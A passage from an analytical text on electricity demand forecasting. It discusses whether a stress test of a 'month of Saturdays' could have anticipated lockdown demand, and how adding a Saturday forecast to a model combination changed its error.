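A builder could have made such a month on purpose, though, by using Saturdays for every day. The Saturday forecast in the table shows roughly how realistic that would have been. By itself it was less accurate than the ordinary model because it predicted too little demand. Actual demand was between the two forecasts, so adding the Saturday forecast to the combination reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. As a stress test, a month of Saturdays would have exposed the model's tendency to predict too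 much when demand falls on working days, but it would have somewhat exaggerated the fall.

So the old record contained usable material for the test, but Obst and colleagues chose Saturdays after seeing what lockdown days looked like. Someone building the test in 2019 would have needed another reason to pick that scenario from the many possible ones, and could not have used the record to estimate how likely it was.
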